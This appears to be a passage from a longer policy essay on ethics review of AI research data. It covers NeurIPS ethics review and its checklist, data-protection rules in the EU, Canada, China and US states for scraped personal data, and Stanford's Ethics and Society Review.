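The published NeurIPS reviews of *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020) are an early example of what ethics review can do. The paper describes software that recognizes the same person or vehicle in pictures from different cameras. It reports tests on several datasets, including Duke University's footage of people walking on campus, which Duke had withdrawn in June 2019.

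Three of the four reviewers at first leaned toward acceptance. One of them had tried to download the Duke footage, found a dead link, and learned that the university had taken the dataset down over privacy. The reviewer pointed out that the paper could make its case with its other datasets. Another reviewer estimated that about 80 percent of the experiments relied on the footage. In their reply, the authors kept citing results from the Duke footage, and the reviewer who had found the dead link complained that this contradicted the concern for privacy in the paper's broader impact statement.

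The conference sent the paper to its ethics panel. The panel's reviewers objected that many of the students probably hadn't known about the cameras, and that students have little power to object when their own university films them. They advised that no accepted NeurIPS paper should use the dataset. The reviewers who had been positive about the paper lowered their scores to just below acceptance.

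The area chair thought it would be unfair to reject the paper for this alone. Duke had withdrawn the data fairly recently, and the authors had pointed out that papers at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, were still using it in 2020. The chair recommended accepting the paper if the authors removed every result based on the Duke footage, told readers that the dataset was no longer available and that they should not use it, and reproduced their findings on other data. The program chairs checked the final version and accepted it. NeurIPS also conditionally accepted a second paper that used the footage.

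This was a good outcome in several ways. The authors removed the results, their readers learned about the problem, and a sound method still got published. But the conference noticed the problem partly because of a broken link, six years after Duke's researchers filmed the students. None of the three conditions required the authors to find out whether people in the replacement datasets had agreed to be filmed. The panel was enforcing Duke's decision to withdraw the footage, which is much easier than judging a dataset that is still online.

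### Consent, or a reason for not asking

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, as Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*. The code requires authors to go through their institution's review process if they interact directly with people, or if a technical system does. Where no formal process exists, they can use "an equivalent informal process", such as review by peers or an internal ethics review.

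Separate provisions cover data, including public data. A dataset should expose as little personally identifiable information as possible unless the people in it gave informed consent. Authors who create a dataset from "real data of real people" should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. Authors should also not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticize it.

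Suppose a university lab scrapes the open forum where Jo, from the first section, writes about Crohn's disease, and submits the result to NeurIPS as a new dataset. The lab had no direct contact with Jo, so the code does not require IRB review. Its data provisions still apply, even though the forum is public. Here NeurIPS expects more than the Common Rule, under which a lab using public data can claim an exemption without explaining why it didn't ask for consent.

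The code sets no standard for the explanation, however, so a weak one may be enough. The lab could truthfully write that it had no way to email thousands of people who post under invented names. The provision also applies only to whoever creates a dataset, so it doesn't require a second lab that downloads the posts and trains a model on them to ask Jo or explain anything. The code's other provisions on data still apply to that lab.

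The Zurich researchers' bots, by contrast, exchanged messages with members of r/ChangeMyView, so that experiment would have fallen under the provision on direct interaction. NeurIPS program chairs also get IRB approval for each randomized experiment they run on the conference's reviewing process.

NeurIPS can impose severe penalties for breaking the code. It can investigate at any time, including after publication, and it can revoke a paper's publication, remove the authors from its reviewing system, inform their institutions, pass their names to other conferences and restrict them at future meetings. But its call for ethics reviewers describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations (NeurIPS, 2026). In past cases of this kind, NeurIPS gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The penalties apply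 only to the paper or its authors, and the conference cannot make anyone delete a dataset.

### Rules at other conferences

Other conferences differ mostly in what they require authors to write. ICML, another large machine learning conference, began requiring an impact statement in 2024 but let authors who saw nothing worth discussing use a stock sentence. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has encouraged authors to discuss ethical considerations and the harm that publishing might cause. CVPR, a computer vision conference, had taken steps to set ethical expectations by 2021.

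ACL, the main conference on language technology, is more relevant to scraped text. Its authors have to say on a checklist whether they discussed how people consented to the use of their data. The question covers data they reuse as well as data they collect. Authors can answer "no" here too, but someone training on Jo's posts would at least have to consider the question. ACL also lets authors add a section on ethics, and 141 of the 604 long papers at its 2022 meeting had one.

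Reviewers of language research also seem quicker to raise concerns. In 2021, reviewers at the North American meeting, NAACL, flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8 percent (NAACL, 2021). The ethics chairs then removed papers that appeared to have been flagged for no good reason. NAACL accepted seven papers conditionally (*Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, 2021). Most had to clarify matters such as what process their human subjects research had gone through and which IRB protocols applied. At ACL's main meeting that year, the ethics committee reviewed 48 papers, accepted 28 conditionally and rejected none.

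Conditions like NAACL's are useful because readers may otherwise be unable to tell whether anyone reviewed a study. But they produce only a report of whatever review took place. If a university had already decided that a scraped dataset involved no human subjects, the authors could satisfy the conference by saying so.

### How often ethics review changes a paper

The NeurIPS organizers have published figures for the first four years, although they counted slightly different things each time.

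| Year | Papers flagged or reviewed for ethics | Outcomes the organizers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally |
| 2022, both tracks | 474 of 10,858 flagged | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023, both tracks | 502 of 13,321 flagged | None reported |

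NeurIPS does not appear to have published comparable figures for 2024, 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Code of Ethics has changed how many papers the conference alters or rejects.

The figures for 2020 look harsh because the conference did not then send every flagged paper to ethics reviewers. In 2021 it sent them all, regardless of their chances of acceptance. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the results. All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually got in. The chairs rejected a ninth paper because the necessary changes could not realistically be made before the deadline for final versions. In most cases, the ethics reviewers' concerns were not serious enough to prevent publication, and the reviewers often asked only for more discussion in the paper.

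NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. Ethical concerns may partly explain this, but some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, and those papers would have done badly anyway.

The same account gives good reason to doubt that reviewers flag the right papers. In an experiment on consistency, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about half a paper, so the committees were not flagging at random. Still, each committee did not flag more than four-fifths of the papers the other flagged.

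Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. When two of them read the same flagged paper, both found an ethical issue about 39 percent of the time, both found none about 35 percent of the time, and they disagreed in the remaining cases. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about bias and fairness and only 13 knew about legal compliance, yet reviewers flagged nearly as many papers for legal problems as for bias. Late in the process, the organizers searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on biometric data, and found papers that everyone had missed.

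Some of the problems they found are close to those that human subjects review addresses. Authors had collected information about individuals without considering privacy or consent, and some had not sought IRB review for work that clearly involved human subjects.

Dataset papers seem to need the most attention. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 81 papers in that year's datasets and benchmarks track. Ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31, rating 25 as serious and four as severe. The issues included consent, anonymity and web scraping. The chairs left the final decision on the four severe cases to the people running the track.

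A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of dataset papers flagged had fallen from 25 to 11 percent, while submissions to the track had more than doubled. (Its totals for 2022 differ somewhat from those given by Luccioni and colleagues.) The chairs saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the figure measures only what reviewers noticed, and the 2021 experiment suggests that reviewers miss a great deal. In the main track, flags for privacy and security rose from 63 to 91. This rise is also hard to interpret, because reviewers had to give a reason for flagging a paper in 2023 but not in 2022.

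### People in the data who are not participants

The NeurIPS checklist has two questions on human subjects. Question 14 asks whether the paper includes the instructions given to participants and details of their pay. Question 15 covers the risks that "study participants" faced, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB "or an equivalent approval/review". The guidelines under each question define N/A to mean that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

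These questions suit a study that hires people to rate chatbots, but they make little sense for Jo, who received no instructions, pay or warning of risks. Authors who scraped her posts would very likely answer N/A.

Scraping does come up elsewhere on the checklist. Scraped datasets count as a safety risk under question 11, and authors should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. They should also give the scraped website's copyright and terms of service, according to the guidelines to question 12. Under question 13, authors releasing something new should discuss whether they had consent from "people whose asset is used". That phrase could mean the people in the data, but it sounds more like the owners of a file.

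A few papers from 2026 illustrate how authors answer. They are examples and can't show how common each kind of answer is.

Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, analyzed records of thousands of people from an old job-training study and a national survey. They answered N/A to question 15 because the data were public and had no identifying details, and wrote that "IRB approval is therefore not applicable."

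In *Who Needs Labels?*, a NeurIPS paper from Meta and several universities, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) adapted an image model to scientific pictures, including hospital patients' chest X-rays. They also answered N/A, explaining that "All datasets used are publicly available and no new data collection was performed." Elsewhere on the checklist they wrote that they had processed no sensitive information, but most people would call a chest X-ray sensitive, even if nobody can tell whose it is. They did take some care with patients' images, since the X-ray they printed as an illustration is one of the authors' own.

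Neither team used scraped data, and both answers are easy to defend under US law if the records identified nobody. But the reason Gardès and colleagues give would apply equally to a public dataset full of names, and the Common Rule might treat research on that dataset as exempt human subjects research. The checklist has no separate answer for exempt research, so N/A can mean either that a study was exempt or that it involved no human subjects.

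Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) also answered N/A in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their dataset records how software searched for the best settings for other software, so it involves no people, but someone who saw only the answers could not tell it apart from the X-rays. They also stated that their work followed the Code of Ethics and left the justification blank. This was harmless here, but it suggests how little effort an answer can take.

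Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *HABIT*. They recorded 164 hours of full-time staff at their own institution working beside robot arms. They held an internal review instead of going to an IRB, and described it as "an equivalent approval" that the NeurIPS code explicitly permits. The three reviewers were the principal investigator, an ethics reviewer from outside the data collection team, and a data security reviewer. The team documented consent, blurred faces in the released videos and set up a procedure for taking recordings down.

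Those protections are better than many people in scraped datasets get. But the review was less independent than an IRB's would be, because the project's head was one of the three reviewers. Employees may also find it awkward to refuse their employer. The code allows an informal process only where no formal one exists. Five of the six authors list a university, KAIST, as well as the company Config, and they do not say in their checklist answer whether KAIST had a process they could have used.

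The answers match whether researchers had direct contact with people more closely than how much risk those people faced. Filming staff who had agreed to it involved a review, consent forms and blurred faces. The answer for the hospital patients was N/A, although their records are probably more private than a video of someone sorting waste.

### Late review and its defenders

Conference reviewers see a project when it is nearly over. By then the researchers have collected the data, trained the model and often put both online, because NeurIPS allows authors to post a paper publicly before review. An IRB can tell researchers to leave out usernames before they copy a forum, but by the time a conference asks them to remove the usernames, other people may already have downloaded the file.

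Reviewers also depend on what authors disclose. If a team scraped a closed support group and described its source only as "online health forums", a reviewer would have little reason to object. Even when the information was in the paper, ethics reviewers in 2021 found it hard to judge the work from the passages the checklist pointed them to, and reading the whole paper was a burden in the short time they had.

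The largest gap in conference requirements is that they don't apply to work that is never submitted. A company that doesn't want to answer a conference's questions can publish a short report on its own website instead. Stricter rules might encourage this, though there is no evidence that the present rules have.

The organizers never meant ethics review to work like an IRB. Bengio and colleagues called the 2021 reviews "educational, not prohibitive", and Luccioni and colleagues argued for establishing norms without penalties or rigid protocols. The organizers did not require IRB approval in 2022 because access to IRBs varies greatly between countries. This concern is reasonable for an international conference, since a strict requirement could shut out researchers who have no board to apply to. Without that requirement, however, the same dataset may get a thorough review in one country and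 none in another.

Defenders can point to several benefits. Authors replied to 31 percent of the ethics reviews in 2021, and some said the advice had helped them make significant improvements. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, conference review, though too late for the submitted project, has led to earlier review of others, including at companies that the Common Rule does not cover. In the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment*, students act as ethics reviewers, using the NeurIPS guidelines.

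All this takes much less work than sending every project to a review board. Most papers never reach an ethics reviewer, and in 2021 each reviewer handled four or five papers. Even if ethics review improves only a few dozen papers a year, it may well be worth the volunteers' time.

The evidence that these requirements change norms is mixed and comes mainly from the organizers. In 2021, a year after the ethics panel had told authors not to use the Duke footage, the organizers were still finding submissions that used it. By 2022 they had responded with a published list of withdrawn datasets that authors and reviewers could check. The list works because it gives everyone a definite rule, but there is no such rule for scraping. During the 2022 reviews, people were still debating whether authors could download data from public repositories to train models at all.

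## How do other legal systems govern the same data?

The European Union protects personal data even when they are publicly available, and its rules bind private companies as well as universities. Canada requires ethics review of some research on public websites, and China requires some companies to run their own ethics committees. Each system addresses some gaps in the US rules but not others. European law gives people rights against a company but does not require independent review before the company starts work. Canadian ethics boards review research in advance, but they have no authority over most companies.

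### Public data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Many US cases depend on whether the data is public and whether its use is research, but these questions hardly matter under the GDPR. Public posts are still personal data, so using only public sources does not exempt a developer. Calling a training run product development does not exempt it either, because the GDPR covers collecting, storing or sorting personal data for almost any purpose outside private life. The regulation can also apply to developers based outside the EU, for example those that process the data through a European office.

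The test of identifiability is also broader than the Common Rule's. It covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, not only what an investigator can readily find out. Those means presumably include an AI agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested, which can name the writer of an anonymous post for a few dollars.

Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process the data. It needs a legal basis, which can be consent but does not have to be.

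### The 2026 draft guidelines on scraping

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on how these duties apply to AI training. The draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers only private organizations. A public university that scrapes a forum must still comply with the GDPR, but the draft does not explain how. The EDPB took comments until October 30 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described major changes as unlikely.

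Under the draft, a developer that hires a firm to scrape data and tells it what to collect is generally the controller, the party responsible for the data. If the developer downloads a dataset that someone else scraped independently, each is responsible for its own part. Dividing a project therefore does not remove responsibility for either part, whereas in the United States it can mean that neither part needs review.

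Under the next principle, purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for a specified purpose and may not later use them in a way incompatible with it. This is awkward for developers of foundation models, who may not yet know what people will use their models for. The board recommends that these developers at least describe their objective, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

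The developer must then limit what it collects. The board wants it to set precise criteria before scraping, consider using synthetic data, filter out data such as bank details, and skip sites whose operators object through a robots.txt file or similar means. It should also skip some categories of site, such as social networks used mainly by children. Large training sets remain lawful if the personal data in them are necessary.

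Developers must also inform people. They can skip individual notices if these would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but must then publish a notice that identifies their sources as fully as they can. The board warns against relying on this exception routinely, except for research, archiving or statistics.

As for the legal basis, the board thinks consent will hardly ever work, because a scraper usually has no way of contacting people. It rejects the idea that people consent to scraping by posting publicly, or that a site consents for them by not having a robots.txt file. That leaves "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

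1. The developer or someone else has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot that assists users.
2. The developer needs the personal data for that interest and has no equally effective but less intrusive option.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third condition is the balancing test, which depends on how sensitive the data are, how the use could affect the people described, and whether they could reasonably expect it. Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favor, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires.

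| What the developer does | The board's view |
|---|---|
| Collects social media and forum posts from the past 20 years, without direct identifiers | It need not inform each person, but must publish a notice and take other precautions |
| Fine-tunes a model on a closed group of 5,000 people and has their names and email addresses | It should inform each person |
| Scrapes a site that blocks crawlers and forbids AI training on its users' data | The users cannot reasonably expect this |
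| Collects public voice recordings for a voice generator, with no safeguards | It cannot rely on legitimate interest |
| Trains a text model only on open sources that people clearly chose to make public, with safeguards against memorization | It generally passes the balancing test |

The last example permits less than it appears to, because a crawler cannot detect whether the person described on a page chose to publish the information.

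Special categories of data are the hardest to handle. The GDPR prohibits processing information about health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions and some other subjects unless an exception applies, and any large crawl will contain plenty of it. In a 2019 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds a search engine only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. The board thinks similar reasoning could protect a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, provided it filters its sources, deletes what it finds, tests whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, and monitors the model's output.

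The comparison with search engines has an obvious weakness because a search engine can remove a link quickly, while the board itself concedes that deleting personal data from a trained model is difficult. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the law blog Privacy World, welcomes the board's candor about such limits but objects that the board did not always adjust its requirements to account for them.

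### A company scrapes a health forum

Suppose that Jo, the forum user from the first section, lives in Cork, and that the start-up scraping her open forum to build a chatbot for people with chronic illness has its office in Dublin.

Her posts are almost certainly personal data because, although she uses an invented name, she mentions her town and hospital. The start-up can probably show a legitimate interest, since a chatbot that assists users is one of the board's examples. Showing necessity is harder, because the start-up would have to explain why it could not remove usernames and places first.

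The balancing test could go either way. Jo put the posts on an open page herself, which makes it more likely that she could expect others to use them. But they describe an illness she has hidden from her employer, and she was writing for a few dozen regulars. The start-up's case would be much weaker if the forum had barred crawlers and the start-up had ignored this.

Because the posts are health data, the start-up would need an exception as well as a good case on legitimate interest. It cannot use the search engine argument, since it wants the posts because they are about illness. It would probably rely on the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" rather than on explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice read this exception narrowly, requiring a clear choice to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Posting on an open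 forum may be such a choice, though Jo could reply that she used a false name because she did not want to be public. The exception would not cover a post about her sister's miscarriage, because the sister published nothing.

The start-up should also tell the forum's members. It doesn't have their email addresses, but it is dealing with only one forum and could ask the owner to post a notice. It would therefore have difficulty claiming that telling them took disproportionate effort.

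A developer whose general crawler picked up the same forum among millions of pages could more plausibly claim that it never meant to collect health data. But the board expects developers to exclude sites that by their nature contain sensitive data, and a forum for people with Crohn's disease is a clear example. A developer that followed the draft would probably leave Jo's forum out of its crawl.

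If a company copied Jo's posts, she could object, ask for their deletion, complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. But she would first have to find out, and by then the company might already have trained the model.

### Allowances for scientific research

The GDPR gives scientific researchers several concessions, so a developer has reason to claim that its work is research. In the United States, a developer has reason to deny this, because a project generally needs ethics review only if it is research.

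Researchers who take suitable precautions, such as replacing names with codes, can generally reuse data collected for another purpose. They can also more easily skip notifying each person. National or EU law can let them use health data without consent, and they can refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the study.

The concessions make the definition of research important, and European institutions have been trying to improve it. The European Data Protection Board adopted draft guidelines and took comments until June 25, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. In a negotiating draft, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed to define research by its independence, its contribution to the public interest, its methods and ethical standards, and whether others can verify the results.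 In an earlier draft, the Council added that a controller's own word should not determine whether its work counts as research. A company that trains a model in secret and publishes only a product announcement would struggle to meet these criteria.

### Ireland's regulator

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the EU's supervision of them. The regulator's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how it dealt with AI products from 2021 to 2025. Much of this work is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company brings a planned product to the regulator, whose staff look for risks and recommend changes before the launch. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the regulator discussed about 180 AI products and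 services in those years.

This is the closest equivalent to IRB review in European data protection, since someone outside the company examines a project before it affects many people. But participation is voluntary, and the reviewers are a regulator's staff rather than a board with mixed membership.

Such talks can lead companies to change their plans. Several had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. These agents also see messages from everyone who writes to the user, including people who have not agreed to this. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) reports that the companies have now committed not to train on private communications, a practice the regulator considers incompatible with the GDPR. Several also promised not to train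 on special categories of data. The regulator did not name the companies, so users cannot check whether a particular one made these promises. The promise about private messages would not help Jo, whose posts are on an open page.

### The Digital Omnibus

To make AI training easier, the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 that recognized AI development as a potential legitimate interest. Developers would still have had to pass the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

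Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states opposed the new article. They had changed their minds by October 21, when they agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their version, Article 88 bis, would let developers rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the balancing test would remain. Training data could contain special categories of personal data only as an unintended residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

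The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text presumes a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever AI is involved, and that the safeguards the Council mentions only repeat duties companies already have. It is right about at least one safeguard, the right to object. People can already object to processing based on legitimate interest, but they have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company with compelling grounds can refuse. The Commission had offered an unconditional right to object. It is less certain that the balancing test would become a formality, since regulators and courts would still have to apply it. The test does not always stop companies now. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to block Meta from training on its users' public posts.

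White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states also rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. But Cornelißen describes a new rule under which data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people. This would bring European law closer to the Common Rule and create the same problem with posts like Jo's, which can identify her even without a username.

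None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament was due to settle its own in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October.

### Canada

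Canada's research ethics policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), is closer to the Common Rule in form. Institutions that receive money from the three federal research agencies must apply it to all research on people under their auspices, whoever pays for it. Research ethics boards review the research.

Under the policy, researchers can skip review if they use only information in the public domain and the people it concerns have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The American exemption for public information lacks the second condition. The policy also exempts records that the public can obtain under a law that protects them. It says people can expect some privacy even on sites the public can reach, such as chat rooms and self-help groups with restricted membership. Jo's forum has no restrictions, so a researcher could argue that it is exempt. But it is otherwise a self-help group,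 and the policy tells researchers to ask the board when in doubt.

Researchers also need review if they combine public sources in a way that could produce new identifiable information. This addresses one of Metcalf and Crawford's main complaints about the American rule. A Canadian university team would have had to submit the Banksy study to its review board before starting. The policy also requires review when researchers link anonymous datasets and the result could be traced to a particular Indigenous community, even if no individual is identifiable.

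An AI company that takes no agency money and works with no university isn't bound by these research ethics rules. It still has to follow privacy law, which in Canada has traditionally defined publicly available information narrowly. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview AI had broken the law by scraping photographs of faces from the web. In 2025 an Alberta court held that the province's exception for publicly available information was so narrow that it unjustifiably limited free expression.

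### China

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which ten government departments issued on a trial basis in 2023, apply to companies as well as universities, hospitals and research institutes. A company working in AI must set up a review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the company, and must approve a project before it starts.

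The measures define research with human participants to include work that uses personal information, with no exception for public sources. Read literally, they would require a company to have its committee review a plan to train on Jo's forum. The measures also cover work with no human participants if it could endanger health, the environment or public order, so a committee can consider harm to people who aren't in the data. Committees have to check on approved projects, normally at least once a year, which might have caught Duke's outdoor filming much sooner.

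China requires a second review by outside experts for some kinds of AI projects. These include algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, which suggests that the government is protecting its own control as well as people's welfare. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI, under which committees would examine how developers choose training data and guard against bias.

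Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have also needed consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. One ground covers information that people have disclosed themselves, if they have not refused and the company uses it within reasonable limits. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly review committees apply any of these rules, because the committees belong to the organizations they oversee and rarely publish their reasoning.

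### Privacy laws in US states

California, Virginia and many other states have general privacy laws for companies, but these mostly exclude publicly available information. The exception usually covers government records, material in widely distributed media, and anything a company reasonably believes a person lawfully made available to the general public. It normally doesn't apply if the person limited the information to a specific audience. These laws would therefore probably protect posts in a closed patients' group but not Jo's open posts. California does not treat biometric information as public if a company collected it without the person's knowledge. Illinois goes further, requiring companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces, with no general exception for photographs already online.

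### Data protection compared with human subjects review

Data protection law covers the companies that the Common Rule misses, and regulators can punish them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish regulator has imposed fines totalling €4.04 billion since May 2018, including €530.77 million in 2025. These totals cover every kind of violation, and nearly all of the 2025 figure was a single fine on TikTok, mainly for sending users' data to China. Fines are also less effective against a company with no European office. Several regulators have fined Clearview AI for scraping photos of faces but have had trouble collecting the money.

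The GDPR gives these rights to Jo personally, which is another advantage over a review that may end in a waiver of consent. She can object even though nobody asked her first, and she can complain to a regulator without proving harm. Groups such as noyb can bring complaints for people who lack the time or knowledge.

A European company usually judges for itself whether its project complies with data protection law. It writes its own balancing test and, for risky work, its own impact assessment. It must consult the regulator beforehand only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. This is close to the self-assessment that the US government proposed for researchers in 2015 and then dropped, although a European regulator can later demand to see the company's reasoning and overrule it. That review may come too late if the model has already been trained on the data.

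Europe also has research ethics committees, and a university that scraped Jo's forum might have to satisfy one as well as the GDPR. The Zurich experiment shows that these committees do not always have the power to stop a study. Private developers often do not have to satisfy a committee.

Both systems protect groups poorly, though European law does somewhat better. In the earlier example of an insurer that screens applicants' writing for signs of Crohn's disease, an applicant who never visited the forum has no rights over the training data. She does have rights against the insurer, because it is processing her writing. It is probably also inferring something about her health, which would require an exception to the GDPR's prohibition on using health data. The GDPR can therefore protect her when someone uses the model on her, but it gives her no say in whether the developer builds it.

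## What form of oversight would fit foundation models?

Foundation models probably need several forms of oversight, because no single body could handle both a web crawl and a few hundred posts from a patients' forum. A committee can read the posts and talk to the forum's moderators, but a crawl is too large for anyone to read, and the companies that train the largest models mostly answer to no research ethics board. Scholars and regulators have suggested at least six remedies, including broadening the Common Rule and paying people for their pictures.

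### What to ask of a proposal

The cases so far suggest six criteria.

- Does it reach companies? They train the largest models, mostly with their own money.
- Does it act before anyone collects the data? A reviewer who arrives later may find that copies have already spread.
- Does it weigh group harm, such as an insurer using a model on people who never visited the forum where Jo, from the first section, writes about Crohn's disease?
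- Can it cope with data about millions of people, whom nobody can contact or assess one by one?
- Does it follow a dataset after release?
- Can it stop or change the work? Zurich's ethics committee gave sensible advice, which the researchers ignored.

A proposal could meet all six criteria and still be a bad idea if it cost too much or kept people from studying what others publish. The criteria also conflict to some extent, because reviewers have the most influence before a project starts, when they know least about what people will do with the model.

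### A wider Common Rule

Regulators could narrow the exemption for public data, perhaps by adding Canada's condition that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. They could also change what counts as identifiable. In 2015 the federal departments proposed a similar change, which would have treated biospecimens, such as leftover blood and tissue, as human subjects even without the donor's name, and required consent before researchers reused them. *Our Theater of Anonymity* suggests that the departments were reacting to news coverage of past misuse, the best-known case being that of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells became a highly profitable cell line without her knowledge. The departments dropped the proposal in 2017.

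A similar rule for text could treat any long piece of personal writing as identifiable, with or without a name. Labs would no longer have to guess whether an AI agent could trace the writer. But this rule alone would not protect Jo's open posts, because the exemption for public data already covers information that identifies people. Regulators would have to change that exemption too.

Even then, SACHRP expected boards to waive consent for most such research, and boards would still have to disregard most group harm. Carolyn Chapman and colleagues have proposed revising the Common Rule so that boards consider group harm. Their article drew 15 published commentaries and an editorial, and they replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025).

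The editorial *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shares their concern but opposes the remedy. It describes IRBs as overburdened and their members as poorly trained. It also argues that informed consent cannot deal with group harm, because a person who refuses to join a study is still exposed if other members of the group agree. Waeiss and colleagues help run a rival form of review at Stanford, so they are not neutral, but their point about consent is hard to answer. They weaken their case somewhat by noting that only the United States forbids its ethics committees to consider such consequences. If committees elsewhere may consider them, the task is presumably possible.

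A wider Common Rule would keep the system's main strength, a board's power to stop a project before it begins. It would not apply to a company that pays for its own training run unless lawmakers also extended the rule to private research, as Maryland has.

### Review before funding at Stanford

In 2020, Stanford University began requiring researchers who win grants from its AI institute to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before they receive the money. The review looks at risks to society instead of risks to research subjects. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

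1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal, usually a page or more. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other countries, then explain how the design of the project will reduce those risks.
2. The institute judges the proposals on their merits and forwards only the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most.
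4. The panel either clears the project or asks the researchers to respond. When the exchange ends, it makes a recommendation to the institute, which has the final say.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, so it is much faster than the worst IRB delays.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project, so any benefit must have come from changes to the projects. Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects replied to a survey, and 58 percent said the process had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, though some only if the institute required it.

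These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small group. The margin of error on the 58 percent runs from 37 to 77 percent, and a few researchers had applied to the program partly because it included the review. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made. One team developing technology for buildings said it might reorganize its whole project around privacy. Evidence about conference review has a similar gap. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies did not examine whether ethics reviews shape research.

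Scraped data received little attention at Stanford. None of the 35 statements on small projects mentioned the problem of using public data from people who did not know about the research, and panelists raised it for only two projects. A panel that is free to consider anything may still overlook people like Jo unless its form includes a question about them. Review can also come too late. One researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

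The panel's later work is more relevant to group harm. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. Bias came up in the reviews of 80 percent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and loss of privacy in 45 percent. The discussion of one proposed tool for diagnosing certain cancers covered the danger that insurers would use it to deny claims. Jo's forum could create nearly the same danger for other people with Crohn's disease, and an IRB is not supposed to weigh it.

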